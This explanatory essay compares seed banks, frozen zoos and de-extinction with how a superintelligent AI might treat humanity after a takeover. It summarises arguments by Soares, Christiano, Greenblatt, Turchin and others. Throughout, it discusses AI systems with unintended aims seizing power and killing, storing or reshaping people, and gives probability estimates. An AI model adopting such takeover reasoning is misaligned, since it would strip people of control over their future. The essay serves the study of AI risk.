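# Seed banks, frozen zoos and de-extinction as precedents for how a more powerful AI might preserve humanity

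## How people keep species as seeds, cells and DNA

Ex situ ("off-site") conservation means keeping plants and animals, or living parts of them, outside their natural habitat. Zoos and botanic gardens are its oldest forms. Over roughly the last century, biologists have added seed banks, which hold dried and chilled seeds, and frozen zoos or cryobanks, which hold animal cells, eggs, sperm and embryos in liquid nitrogen. A smaller group of researchers works on de-extinction, the attempt to produce living organisms that are, or resemble, members of an extinct species. People built these stores while continuing to clear the habitats of many of the species in them, and some writers on AI risk treat that record as a precedent for how a far more powerful AI might treat people.

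### Living collections and stored material

A living collection consists of whole organisms, such as the animals in a zoo or the trees in a botanic garden. They grow, age and breed, and their keepers have to raise each new generation. Stored material means seeds, cells, gametes (eggs and sperm), tissue or DNA. It takes up little room and changes very little in cold storage, as long as the equipment works.

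Official counts of extinction depend on whether living organisms survive. The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of extinction risk, has a category called Extinct in the Wild, between Critically Endangered and Extinct, for species that survive only in human care or far outside their former range. Père David's deer has long been the standard example. The last herd in China died out around 1900, but the species survived in European deer parks, and conservationists later sent animals from those parks back to China.

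A species can be extinct even when its frozen cells are alive. The San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, the charity that runs the San Diego Zoo, made a cell line from the last living po'ouli, a Hawaiian honeycreeper. In *The Frozen Zoo* (2025), the charity describes the cell line as the first viable material from an extinct species to go into frozen storage. Seeds are harder to classify because each one contains a whole plant embryo. Kew's seed vault in Sussex holds a handful of species that are extinct in the wild, according to BBC Science Focus in *The world's biggest 'doomsday vault' has now been opened. Here's what's inside*.

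### What each kind of material can yield

Seeds are easier to turn back into living organisms than cells or DNA, because a seed carries its own embryo and usually its own food. It needs water, warmth and light, but no mother. *Seed bank in England marks 25 years of preserving plant diversity* (Hasnath, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes the process at Kew. New seeds dry for about three months at 15°C and 15% humidity. Technicians clean them with sieves, brushes and a machine that separates seed from dust by air pressure. They then test whether a sample sprouts in dishes under the light and temperature of the plant's home climate. Batches that pass are stored in sealed glass jars and foil packets at −20°C. Scientists at the bank estimate that each 1% cut in moisture, and each 5°C drop in temperature, can double a seed's life.

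To grow a plant from a stored seed, a grower lets the seed take up water, waits for it to germinate and raises the seedling in a nursery. Restoring a population takes many more seeds. *Mind the gap* (Dhanjal-Adams, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) explains Kew's standard for a useful collection, 1,050 seeds from at least 50 parent plants. Kew treats 500 seeds as the absolute minimum for re-establishing a population that has vanished from the wild. Another 100 are for working out how to germinate the species, and 50 are for a first test of whether the batch is alive. The remaining 400 are a reserve for later monitoring and research. Collecting from 50 parents helps avoid inbreeding, but a plant close to extinction may not have that many left.

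Botanists call plants that do not suit this treatment exceptional species. Some produce no seeds, too few seeds, or seeds that collectors cannot reach. Others have recalcitrant seeds, which die when they dry out, seeds that survive drying but age quickly in the cold, or deeply dormant seeds that take a very long time to germinate. Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues note that published predictions of how many plants are exceptional range from 8% to 66%, which suggests how little anyone knows about most seeds. The alternatives for these plants are living collections, propagation from cuttings or tissue, or freezing in liquid nitrogen. Oaks are a familiar example, and the San Diego team has devised a way to freeze embryos from one of them, Nuttall's scrub oak.

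Most frozen zoos keep body cells. Animals have no equivalent of the seed, which a keeper can dry, store and later grow without a parent. In *Saving for the Future*, the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance lists its living stock as fibroblasts, which are cells of skin and connective tissue, together with sperm, ova, embryos and reproductive tissue. Technicians grow fibroblasts from a small piece of skin, add a chemical that limits ice damage, and lower them into liquid nitrogen at about −196°C. After thawing, the cells divide again and produce more skin cells, which are useful for studying chromosomes, disease and kinship, but they can't produce an animal unaided.

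A laboratory can produce an animal from a stored cell by cloning. It takes an egg, usually from a related species or breed, and replaces the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, with the nucleus of the stored cell. A chemical or electrical trigger then starts the egg dividing. If an embryo forms, a vet transfers it to the womb of a surrogate mother, though most such embryos fail before birth. Stored cells are therefore much more useful when a close relative is alive to supply eggs and wombs. The domestic horse does this for Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Mongolian steppe, and the San Diego store's cells from that species have yielded live foals, the first from cells about 40 years old. Cloning the po'ouli would be much harder because a bird's embryo develops on a large yolk inside a shell, so the mammal procedure does not carry over directly. The San Diego staff write that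 the uses of the po'ouli's cells are still unknown.

Sperm and eggs each carry half of an animal's genes. They have a great advantage over body cells because they produce animals with new mixtures of genes, while cloning copies the genes of an existing animal. Frozen sperm can produce offspring decades after the male has died if there is a living female, or at least her eggs and a womb. Eggs are larger and more watery than sperm and survive freezing less well. A frozen embryo already has its full set of genes from both parents and needs only a surrogate.

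DNA alone cannot produce an organism because it is inert outside a cell. A biobank may hold it as an extract in a tube, as tissue whose cells are dead, or as sequence data, a computer file recording the order of the genetic letters. Biologists can use it to work out how inbred a population was, who was related to whom, or which genes set a species apart. To get an animal from it, a laboratory would have to copy the important differences into the living cells of a related species and then clone an animal from those cells. That is why the Australian Academy of Science, in *Could frozen zoos save animals from extinction?*, says that properly stored cells and DNA could "in theory" bring back species that die out in future, but calls the return of the thylacine, the carnivorous marsupial of Tasmania, an enormous technical challenge. Bringing back a species from stored cells is much closer to being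 practical than bringing one back from DNA.

### The main stores

The best-known seed bank is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, often called the doomsday vault in newspapers, which the Norwegian government opened in 2008 inside a mountain on an Arctic island. Its operators say in *Purpose, operations and organisation* that its main value is in backing up individual genebanks (seed collections for plant breeding and research) that lose their seeds to natural disaster, war, mismanagement or a change of policy, though it may also have a role after a global catastrophe. Storage is free. The Crop Trust, which helps to run the vault, compares the arrangement to a safety deposit box on its *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* page, because only the institution that deposited a box can withdraw and open it. The depositors, rather than the vault, grow fresh seed and give samples to researchers.

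The Svalbard Global Seed Vault held 1,401,285 seed samples after its 70th deposit, in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October another 21 genebanks added more than 16,000, including 773 from Ukraine. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported this in *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) and put the number of genebanks with seed in the vault at over 130. The samples come from far fewer species. The vault's home page listed 6,536 before the June deposit, or roughly 210 samples for each. Nearly all are crops and their wild relatives. The depositors are protecting the variety within crops such as wheat, rice and sorghum for the sake of future harvests.

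The Millennium Seed Bank, which the Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, opened in 2000 at Wakehurst in Sussex, stores the seeds of wild plants. *Millennium Seed Bank Partnership (MSBP)* describes its purpose as insurance against extinction in the native habitat, with a focus on threatened plants and those most useful to people. The bank holds over 2.5 billion seeds from more than 40,000 species, according to Kew's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026), which also reports trials of freezing for seeds that cannot be stored in an ordinary vault. More than 275 partners in 100 countries and territories support the work. Including the seeds those partners keep in their own countries, Dhanjal-Adams and colleagues count 223,876 collections of 52,874 taxa (species, subspecies and varieties). Unlike the Svalbard vault, Kew sends seeds to researchers and other genuine users who ask for them.

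The largest store of living animal cells is the Frozen Zoo in San Diego. Kurt Benirschke, a researcher at the zoo, began freezing cells there in 1975, about twenty years before cloning from an adult animal's cells was possible. His maxim was "You must collect things for reasons you don't yet understand." The collection now has cells from more than 11,500 individual animals of some 1,300 species or subspecies, and the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo* page also lists over 2,300 gametes from more than 470. The cells come from an average of about nine animals per species or subspecies, though the number surely varies. Outside researchers can get limited access to samples for non-commercial conservation projects.

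The Frozen Ark, a British charity, began with a study of land snail evolution by Bryan Clarke, his wife Ann Clarke and their colleagues. During the study the snails began to disappear. By Frozen Ark's account, about a hundred species died out in some 15 years after a government scheme introduced two alien species of snail. The researchers brought surviving *Partula* snails to England, started a breeding programme at London Zoo, and froze tissue to preserve the DNA so that the study could continue. In 2004 the Clarkes and the biologist Anne McLaren turned this into a general project, with the University of Nottingham, the Natural History Museum and the Zoological Society of London as founding partners, according to Cardiff University's *Frozen Ark Project*. The project aims to safeguard the DNA, tissue and viable cells of endangered animals, so only some of its material could, in principle,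 be used for cloning. *'Frozen Ark' collects animal DNA in face of mass extinction* (2015) reported 48,000 samples from some 5,500 species, spread over 22 partners. Those figures are more than ten years old, and the species total is not directly comparable with San Diego's because the two measure different things.

Nature's SAFE (Save Animals From Extinction), a British biobank that began freezing samples in 2020, accepts only live cells and tissue. In *Species Preserved*, it reports holding samples from 428 species, including Père David's deer. As at Svalbard, samples remain the property of the institution that sent them, which can ask for them back. Much larger schemes are planned, including a "BioVault" for the roughly 2,300 species under the US Endangered Species Act, described in *US to create genomic and cellular 'BioVault' for endangered species* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

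### Three routes to de-extinction

Colossal Biosciences, the Texas company behind the BioVault, is best known for de-extinction, which researchers pursue in three ways. In back-breeding, breeders mate living descendants that still show ancestral traits, generation after generation, until the offspring look like the ancestor. Several projects are doing this with cattle to recreate the look of the aurochs, the wild ox that died out in 1627. Cloning, described above, needs an intact nucleus, so it works only for species whose cells somebody froze in time. Genome editing starts from the extinct animal's DNA sequence and needs none of its cells. A laboratory compares the sequence with a living relative's, edits the relative's cells at chosen points, and clones the edited cells. Colossal edited grey wolf cells to make the animals it presented in 2025 as dire wolves, an Ice Age predator. Back-breeding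 and editing both produce what biologists call a proxy, a living organism that stands in for the extinct species but is not identical to it.

### The question about AI

In an AI takeover, AI systems with aims their makers did not intend would gain effectively all power over human affairs. They might kill everyone. They might keep people alive, in large or small numbers, in conditions people would choose or in something closer to an enclosure. Or they might keep only records, such as genomes, frozen cells, brain scans and libraries, from which they could make people again if they wanted to. Nobody has observed a takeover, so some writers look for guidance in the closest precedent, how people treat the species they displace.

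Optimists argue that people spend money and effort saving species that they displaced and that bring them little profit, so an AI with far greater means and even a slight regard for people might well use a small share of its resources to let them live. Pessimists reply that the freezers hold only samples, that most of the animals that lost their habitat died, and that an AI that kept humanity this way would do nothing for anyone now alive. Sceptics doubt that the comparison can support either conclusion, because human feeling for other species comes from human evolution and culture, and an AI would acquire its aims differently.

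## The hopeful reading: powerful agents pay to keep what they displace

The hopeful reading starts from how little an AI would give up by leaving people alive. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI with no interest in people either way would kill them all. It could burn living things for energy, Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to capture its light, and people who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build a rival to it. Soares expected readers to bring up animals such as horses, which some people still keep because they enjoy them, although cars made most horses useless. He agreed that an AI with similar preferences about people would spare them, but he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving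 alignment, which means giving an AI the aims its makers intend.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that the argument needed quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people, mostly by saving time. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people, so sparing them means growing more slowly for a while. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. A month matters to an AI with very long plans because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, but this happens over billions of years, so the loss is something like one part in tens of billions. The other gains looked smaller to him. Burning the biosphere would speed up growth slightly, and even a moderately advanced civilisation could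 guard itself against humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Alexey Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimated a similar figure from the mass of materials needed. He put the International Space Station at roughly 300 tons for six people and assumed that an AI could manage with 10 tons a person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. Earth is some 60 billion times heavier than that, and it makes up only about half of the solid matter within easy reach in the inner solar system. Housing all of humanity would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. The estimate assumes that everyone lives in a space habitat, and it leaves out energy, computing and delay.

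### What people spend on weaker species

Christiano argued that if the gain from killing people is that small, almost any preference about them, for or against, would outweigh it. Most human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment, sparing people they hardly care about, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

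In another exchange with Soares, Christiano called the preference that matters most here "kindness", which he defined as the share of its resources an agent would give to helping existing weak agents get what they themselves want. Enjoying the look of cows does not count, because a person with that preference might be happier with a better-looking replacement. Christiano had in mind very small shares, enough for a trivial effort but far too little for a sacrifice. He thought humanity's share was well over a millionth. An AI that would kill everyone to gain a trillionth would therefore have to be about a million times less kind than people, and he saw no good reason to be confident of that. Developers train AI systems to behave in ways people like and to imitate human writing, and a mind with many loosely connected preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Sceptics doubt that one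 kind species is much evidence about AI.

The latest spending figures, for 2023, are in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026). UNEP counts $220 billion for "nature-based solutions", meaning work to protect, restore or manage ecosystems that also benefits people. Of that, governments spent $82.2 billion at home on biodiversity and landscape protection. UNEP estimates that meeting international targets would take $571 billion a year by 2030, or 0.5% of world output, which implies a world output of about $114 trillion. The table compares these sums with Christiano's thresholds.

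| | Dollars a year | Multiple of a billionth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| A trillionth of world output | 114 | 0.001 |
| A billionth | 114,000 | 1 |
| A millionth | 114 million | 1,000 |
| Governments' domestic spending on biodiversity and landscapes | 82.2 billion | 720,000 |
| All nature-based solutions | 220 billion | 1.9 million |
| UNEP's estimate of the need by 2030 | 571 billion | 5 million |
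| Finance that harms nature | 7.3 trillion | 64 million |

Governments therefore spend about 0.07% of world output on biodiversity and landscapes, roughly 700 times Christiano's millionth. Not all of this is kindness. People also protect landscapes for clean water, flood control and tourism, and $66 billion of the wider total goes to sustainable farming, forestry and fishing. But even if only one dollar in a thousand of the biodiversity spending were for the sake of the animals and plants themselves, that would still be about 700 times a billionth of world output.

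An obvious objection is that species still vanish even though people spend this far above the threshold. UNEP notes that the wildlife populations monitored by WWF, a conservation charity, have declined by an average of 73% since 1970. For each dollar that went to nature-based solutions in 2023, about $33 went to activities that damage nature. Compared with biodiversity spending alone, the ratio is nearly 90 to 1. Governments supplied $2.4 trillion of the harmful money as subsidies, almost half of them for fossil fuels. Private lenders and investors supplied the other $4.9 trillion, mostly to sectors such as utilities, industry and energy. Hardly any of these people wanted to destroy nature. The damage was a by-product of pursuing other goals, and Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people in the same way.

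Christiano's argument can account for much of this. He accepts that people kill animals when it meaningfully helps them reach some other goal, but denies that they do it for arbitrarily small gains. Sparing wild species is a large sacrifice for people, who need land, food and fuel. They now spend less than two-fifths of the $571 billion, and even the full amount would not be enough unless governments and investors also phased out the harmful finance. An AI that had to give up a billionth of its resources would make a sacrifice at least five million times smaller in proportion to its means. People could be kind enough to make a sacrifice that small even though they fall well short of the one wild species need.

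That works for a forest that stands on good farmland, but less well for species that a cheap precaution would have saved. Nobody set out to kill the *Partula* snails, and it would presumably have cost little not to introduce the two alien species of snail. If losses like this are common, being cheap to save does not protect a species unless somebody is paying attention at the time.

### Greenblatt's estimates

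Ryan Greenblatt estimated probabilities for the whole argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, or turns them into a digital copy when they would object on reflection.

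Greenblatt's estimates are close to Christiano's. An AI that wanted people alive could keep expanding its industry until it was able to build shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt expects this to slow the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and to use well below a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping Earth in good condition would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, would take the fewest resources, which he estimates at about a trillionth or possibly less. An AI with only a very weak motive to preserve people might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, or keep only the uploads.

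Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. The AIs might have this preference themselves, or others might reward them for keeping people alive. Those others could include aliens they meet later, or distant parties with whom they can bargain without communicating because each side predicts what the other would do (acausal trade). He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motive exists and suffices.

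Most of the disagreement is about the 85%. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little, which lowers the 70% to about 10%. In later comments, Greenblatt attributed about 60% of his confidence to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences. He gave only about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own account to spend one part in ten billion of its resources on people. The treatment of endangered species is evidence only about the AI's own preferences, because conservationists preserve species for their own reasons rather than in trade with aliens.

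The rest of the estimate covers the ways in which people might die:

- Industrial expansion has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance of killing everyone.
- An AI that actively wanted to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, adds about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.
- The takeover itself, including failed attempts on the way, kills about a quarter of people in expectation if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone, with a 5% chance of extinction.

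Greenblatt combines these into about a 25% chance of extinction, given a takeover. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other cases, so the expected toll is around half of everyone now alive. He later became somewhat less optimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people, or does something as bad to them, to about 35%. Christiano similarly gives roughly even odds that a takeover kills billions. These are the hopeful estimates, and both men think a takeover would be a disaster even if everybody survived, because people would lose control of their future.

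Greenblatt gives several reasons why a small motive to preserve humans might fail. An AI could be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it values. If several AIs were racing one another and couldn't coordinate, one that paused to build shelters could lose a large part of its share. Christiano makes the same point about war between AIs, which he considers the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. A few days' head start would be worth almost nothing to the AIs as a group but could decide which of them wins. A small motive would also do little to stop an AI from killing people during the takeover, when it might still see them as a threat.

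Of the reasons an AI that cared slightly about people might still fail to keep them alive, neglect bears most directly on the conservation record. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations basically never do a good job on extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work. Thinking about the matter and assigning somebody to it can take more effort than anyone believes it is worth. He considers such neglect plausible but unlikely for AIs, which might be better at looking after small matters during a huge industrial expansion. The history of seed and cell collections fits his remark about people fairly well. The Frozen Zoo exists because Kurt Benirschke made freezing cells his own project, and Kew built a separate institution for wild seeds. Neither began as a side task for builders or farmers clearing land. An AI that cared slightly would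 probably need a similarly dedicated part of itself, with the job of keeping people alive and the authority to delay everything else for a month.

### Keeping people in case they turn out to matter

Turchin's main argument is that even an AI with no kindness toward people has a reason to spare them, because killing everyone is irreversible. An AI that spares people can still kill them later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." Turchin suggests that an AI early in its development might not know what people would be good for. It might want them for simulations of how AIs come about, which would help it guess what other AIs exist in space, or as something to trade with those AIs. Each person also holds information that takes few resources to save and is perhaps impossible to reconstruct. Benirschke made the same argument about skin cells when he advised collecting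 things for reasons you don't yet understand.

An AI that reasoned this way would have little reason to keep people living as they do now, because it would want to preserve the information with as few resources as possible. On Turchin's figures, the data about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of very advanced computing material, while a small group of living people would need a base of a few thousand tons. Keeping Earth whole would take the most resources, because Earth has nearly as much mass as all the other rocky planets, asteroids and moons of the giant planets put together. Turchin asks an AI that must kill people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. A scan may have a higher option value than living people, since the AI could offer it to more kinds of buyer and could use it to make living people later. Unlike stored people, living people might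 also build the rival superintelligence that Soares mentions. Taken alone, the argument from option value supports a seed bank for humanity over a protected habitat.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, relies on curiosity instead. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned an AI called TruthGPT, which would try to understand the universe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him as saying that such an AI is unlikely to annihilate humans because "we are an interesting part of the universe". UnHerd (2023) reported that he compared this to how people treat chimpanzees, which they could wipe out but choose not to. TechYes quoted him as saying, "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats."

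Musk had earlier used the same animals as a warning. In Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, he said humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, so that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain. He called even their jungles "sort of like big cages", and described this as one possible outcome for people. Both remarks fairly describe how chimpanzees live now.

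Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain very few extra robots, all identical to the ones it already had, and would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people develop. This is Christiano's argument that sparing humanity would take few resources, with curiosity as the motive instead of kindness. Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that variety matters as well as quantity. He also said that these were only probabilities, and that he did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

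Patel's objection seems right to me, and curiosity has a further drawback. A kind agent, in Christiano's sense, would try to find out what people want, while a curious one would want to watch them. It could learn a great deal from a small population living in conditions that suited the agent.

### Whether slight caring buys a slight share

Christiano and Greenblatt assume that an AI that cared slightly about people would set aside a small share of its resources for them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called this a fallacy. Suppose an AI had to give up one galaxy, out of the billion or so it could eventually reach, to save Earth. That is a tiny share, but it is also a hundred billion stars, and the AI might prefer to use them for something else. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend all their fruit money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples, unless they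 got tired of peaches.

Let *R* be all the resources the AI can reach and *c* the amount needed to spare people. If the AI gives people a fixed share *s* of its resources, it spares them whenever *s* is greater than *c*/*R*, a threshold that falls as *R* grows. If it instead puts a fixed value *V* on their survival and a value *v* on each unit of resources, it spares them only when *V* is greater than *v* × *c*, however large *R* is.

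The reader who gave 10–15% offered an illustration in which the AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and using a star for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion people are then worth eight million stars. The AI would give up the solar system to save them, but eight million stars is less than a ten-thousandth of a large galaxy. Whether it would spare people therefore depends on how many stars it would lose by delaying a month, which could easily be more than eight million.

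Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he meant being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, however much could be done with that billionth. He agreed that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not do this. But he thought other kinds of caring were natural enough, and noted that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critic answered that thinking in shares of resources suits people, and groups that divide a budget between factions, but fits poorly with an agent that developers have trained towards a goal. Soares worries instead that weak preferences about people would probably be distorted into something people would not want.

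Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, similarly compares a powerful AI to a billionaire. Earth catches less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that left this light for people would give up as little as a billionaire who gave away a few dollars. But strangers generally can't get a few dollars from a billionaire by pointing out how little he would miss them. Defenders of the hopeful reading reply that rich people do pay for things they find significant, as Jeff Bezos did when he recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor. Humanity would probably stand out more to an AI trained on human writing than a stranger does to a billionaire, but nobody knows how much of its resources the AI would devote to people as a result.

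## The pessimistic reading: what is kept is a sample, not a life

An AI that gave people a small share of its resources would still have to choose how to use that share. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this choice in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They doubt that an AI would want to preserve people, because they expect its desires to be strange and unlike human ones. But they conclude that humanity would probably fare badly even if the AI did have the kind of wish that leads people to set up nature reserves.

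The pessimistic case rests on four claims, some from the supplement and some from arguments on internet forums. People save the species that appeal to them. With enough power, they would probably alter what they saved. Someone who values a thing as history or data can often make do with a record of it, and a good record makes the original easier to give up. An AI that behaved the same way might keep something of humanity like San Diego's cell line from the po'ouli, which has outlived the bird.

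### Expected deaths and unlikely exceptions

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to wipe out humanity rather than keep it in cold storage. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the most likely outcome of building a superintelligence is that literally everybody on the planet dies. But in his exchange with Christiano, he said he had not really tried to quantify his confidence and was not sure he would go above 90%.

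*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of the supplement, does not rule out an AI that keeps records of people, or occasionally runs uploaded copies of them in a controlled setting. In the story of human survival it treats as most plausible, the AI records the people who once lived, sends out probes to harvest the energy of the stars, and eventually meets aliens who have a superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and run the copied people for alien purposes. The people in this zoo could debate whether it was technically true that everyone had died. The AI would be keeping the records to sell, so conservation as humans practise it is no guide to that outcome.

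Other participants in the exchange complained that saying flatly that everyone will die hides these possibilities. Soares was partly persuaded and considered adding a footnote, though he thinks most people would still call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a stored copy. Whether such copies count as survival explains little of his disagreement with the optimists. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts unwanted digital copies much as Soares does but is still far more hopeful, mainly because he thinks an AI is more likely to have some reason to keep people alive.

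### Which species people save

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares set aside the many cases in which conservation loses to another goal, since better technology might let people have both. They object instead that people choose which species to save according to their other tastes. People campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity, though the frog became better known when biologists later tried to revive it. People might even prefer to eliminate some species, such as the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills half a million children a year.

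Neglect and dislike would have different consequences if the preserver were very powerful. Hardly anyone wanted the giant earwig gone, but too few people cared about it at a time when every rescue took money and attention. A civilisation that could save every species at trivial expense would have little reason to leave it out, though it might still remove the mosquitoes. Human favouritism is therefore a bad sign for humanity mainly if an AI would dislike people or save only what happened to catch its attention. People would be hard to overlook, since they built the AI and wrote much of the text it learned from.

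Even if humanity is the panda, an AI could be selective about which people it kept. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values an unusual kind of symmetry and finds humans wonderful examples of it. The people now alive would not be the most symmetrical people possible. The AI could do better by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical one or by engineering improved humans, and it could keep more of them if it stored them compactly instead of letting them run around.

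Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with farming. Breeders who wanted more eggs and meat produced hens that lay faster and some chickens with breasts so large that they can't walk. Cattle farmers do not let their animals choose their mates. Yudkowsky and Soares expect there to be far fewer cows if people learn to make beef without them.

Farm animals are a weaker precedent for preservation than pandas, because farmers keep them for what they produce. The comparison fits an AI that wants people as a source of something, such as the truths Musk hopes his AI will value, much better than it fits an AI that cares about people themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some people press factory farms to treat chickens better because they care about the chickens directly. An AI could in theory care about people in the same way, they write, but a love of symmetry or truth would not produce that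 concern.

### Whether a preserver would leave things as they are

Jewel wasps, screwworm flies and botflies are parasites whose larvae grow inside living animals and eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people with the power to change these insects would preserve them exactly as they are. People might engineer larvae that anaesthetise their hosts, or adults that lay their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly find some human states of mind abhorrent and make a new breed of humans without music or loneliness.

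*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* extends the argument. Suppose an AI picked up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want." Its other preferences would distort this one, and even undistorted, it could be satisfied in many ways. The AI might grant any wish, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect a real case would be weirder.

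Soares had already argued that a preserver would edit people, in a reply to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he argued that people who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, to end the suffering of wild animals or to suit their own sense of beauty. An AI that did the same to humanity would end up with a facsimile of it, and Soares does not count building an optimised facsimile as sparing people.

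Christiano answered that people care a little about actual cows getting what they actually want. People try to understand the cows' preferences and avoid doing things that the cows, if they understood them, would regard as "crazy and perverse". He asked Soares to imagine humans meeting a weaker species that could speak clearly and that they had no reason to kill. One of the creatures fears that the humans will remake its society in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano thought ordinary people would consult the creatures, learn that they hated the plan and try something else. He saw pressing on anyway as a habit of some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce.

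Soares doubted that people are kind in this sense. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. Humans would not need to force such changes on another species, because creatures whose preferences are not very consistent might agree to each change in turn and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit to those philosophies permanently if given the power.

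The exchange made Soares slightly more inclined to think that an AI with arbitrary aims might keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He had previously expected it simply to kill them. He put the chance at one in a thousand or more, and was unsure where his view would settle.

Someone who wants to preserve a species will want to change it only if it conflicts with something else they care about. People who want to change screwworms, for example, do so out of sympathy for the animals they infest. Such conflicts are common because people care about many things, and an AI with many preferences might have them too. But parasites are an extreme case, since they torment other animals, while a person's music or loneliness does no comparable harm to anyone else. A closer parallel would be an AI that cared about chickens and saw what people do to them.

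Current practice is mixed evidence on whether people preserve a species as it is or reshape it to their taste. Kew collects seed from many parent plants where it can, although it could keep only the most attractive specimens. Dog breeders, who are no less fond of their animals, have reshaped them for centuries. Conservationists cannot yet easily redesign a wild species, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how the human wish to preserve nature would play out if people had mature technology.

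Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that an AI's concern for the beings who happen to exist would survive long reflection, and was unsure that his own would. People who stopped believing in their ancestors' gods did so without deciding to be harsh to them, because they came to think that "god" was the wrong concept for what they cared about. An AI might come to think the same of "existing weak agents" and be kind to some idealised human instead. Greenblatt replied that this seemed to imply that people, after enough thought, would let humanity die out to free resources for something better, which he found implausible. He expected most people to keep wanting to preserve anyone who wished to live.

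Another commenter noted that many people would make dogs more obedient or less messy if they could, but few would remake a friend to suit their taste. This commenter thought an AI would be more likely to care about people the way people care about animals or cultures than the way they care about friends, because long cultural pressure shaped human friendship and current training would not reproduce it. If that is right, Christiano's cows, whose treatment is not very reassuring, are a better precedent than friendship.

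An AI with some kindness toward people might also have cruel preferences about them. One reader asked why an AI that used a trillionth of its resources to protect weak agents would not use another trillionth to enjoy power over them. Christiano agreed that an AI might well have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want. He thought spite was less likely in AIs than in humans, because he could not see how it would help an AI during training. The reader suggested that training AIs against one another, or trying to teach them a sense of justice, might still produce spite.

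### Whether a record would be enough

An AI that valued humanity as part of its own history would want to keep evidence of it, and living people are only one kind of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might preserve brains in amber, or store a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. They argue in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* that even an AI that cared deeply about its creators might not care about their experience. It might freeze them or keep them alive against their will. Or it might give the last generation a modestly comfortable life, prevent them from having children, and take the rest of the universe for itself.

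Many users of frozen zoos are in a similar position. A biologist who studies chromosomes can work from a tube of skin cells and does not need a living animal. A record satisfies this kind of interest almost completely.

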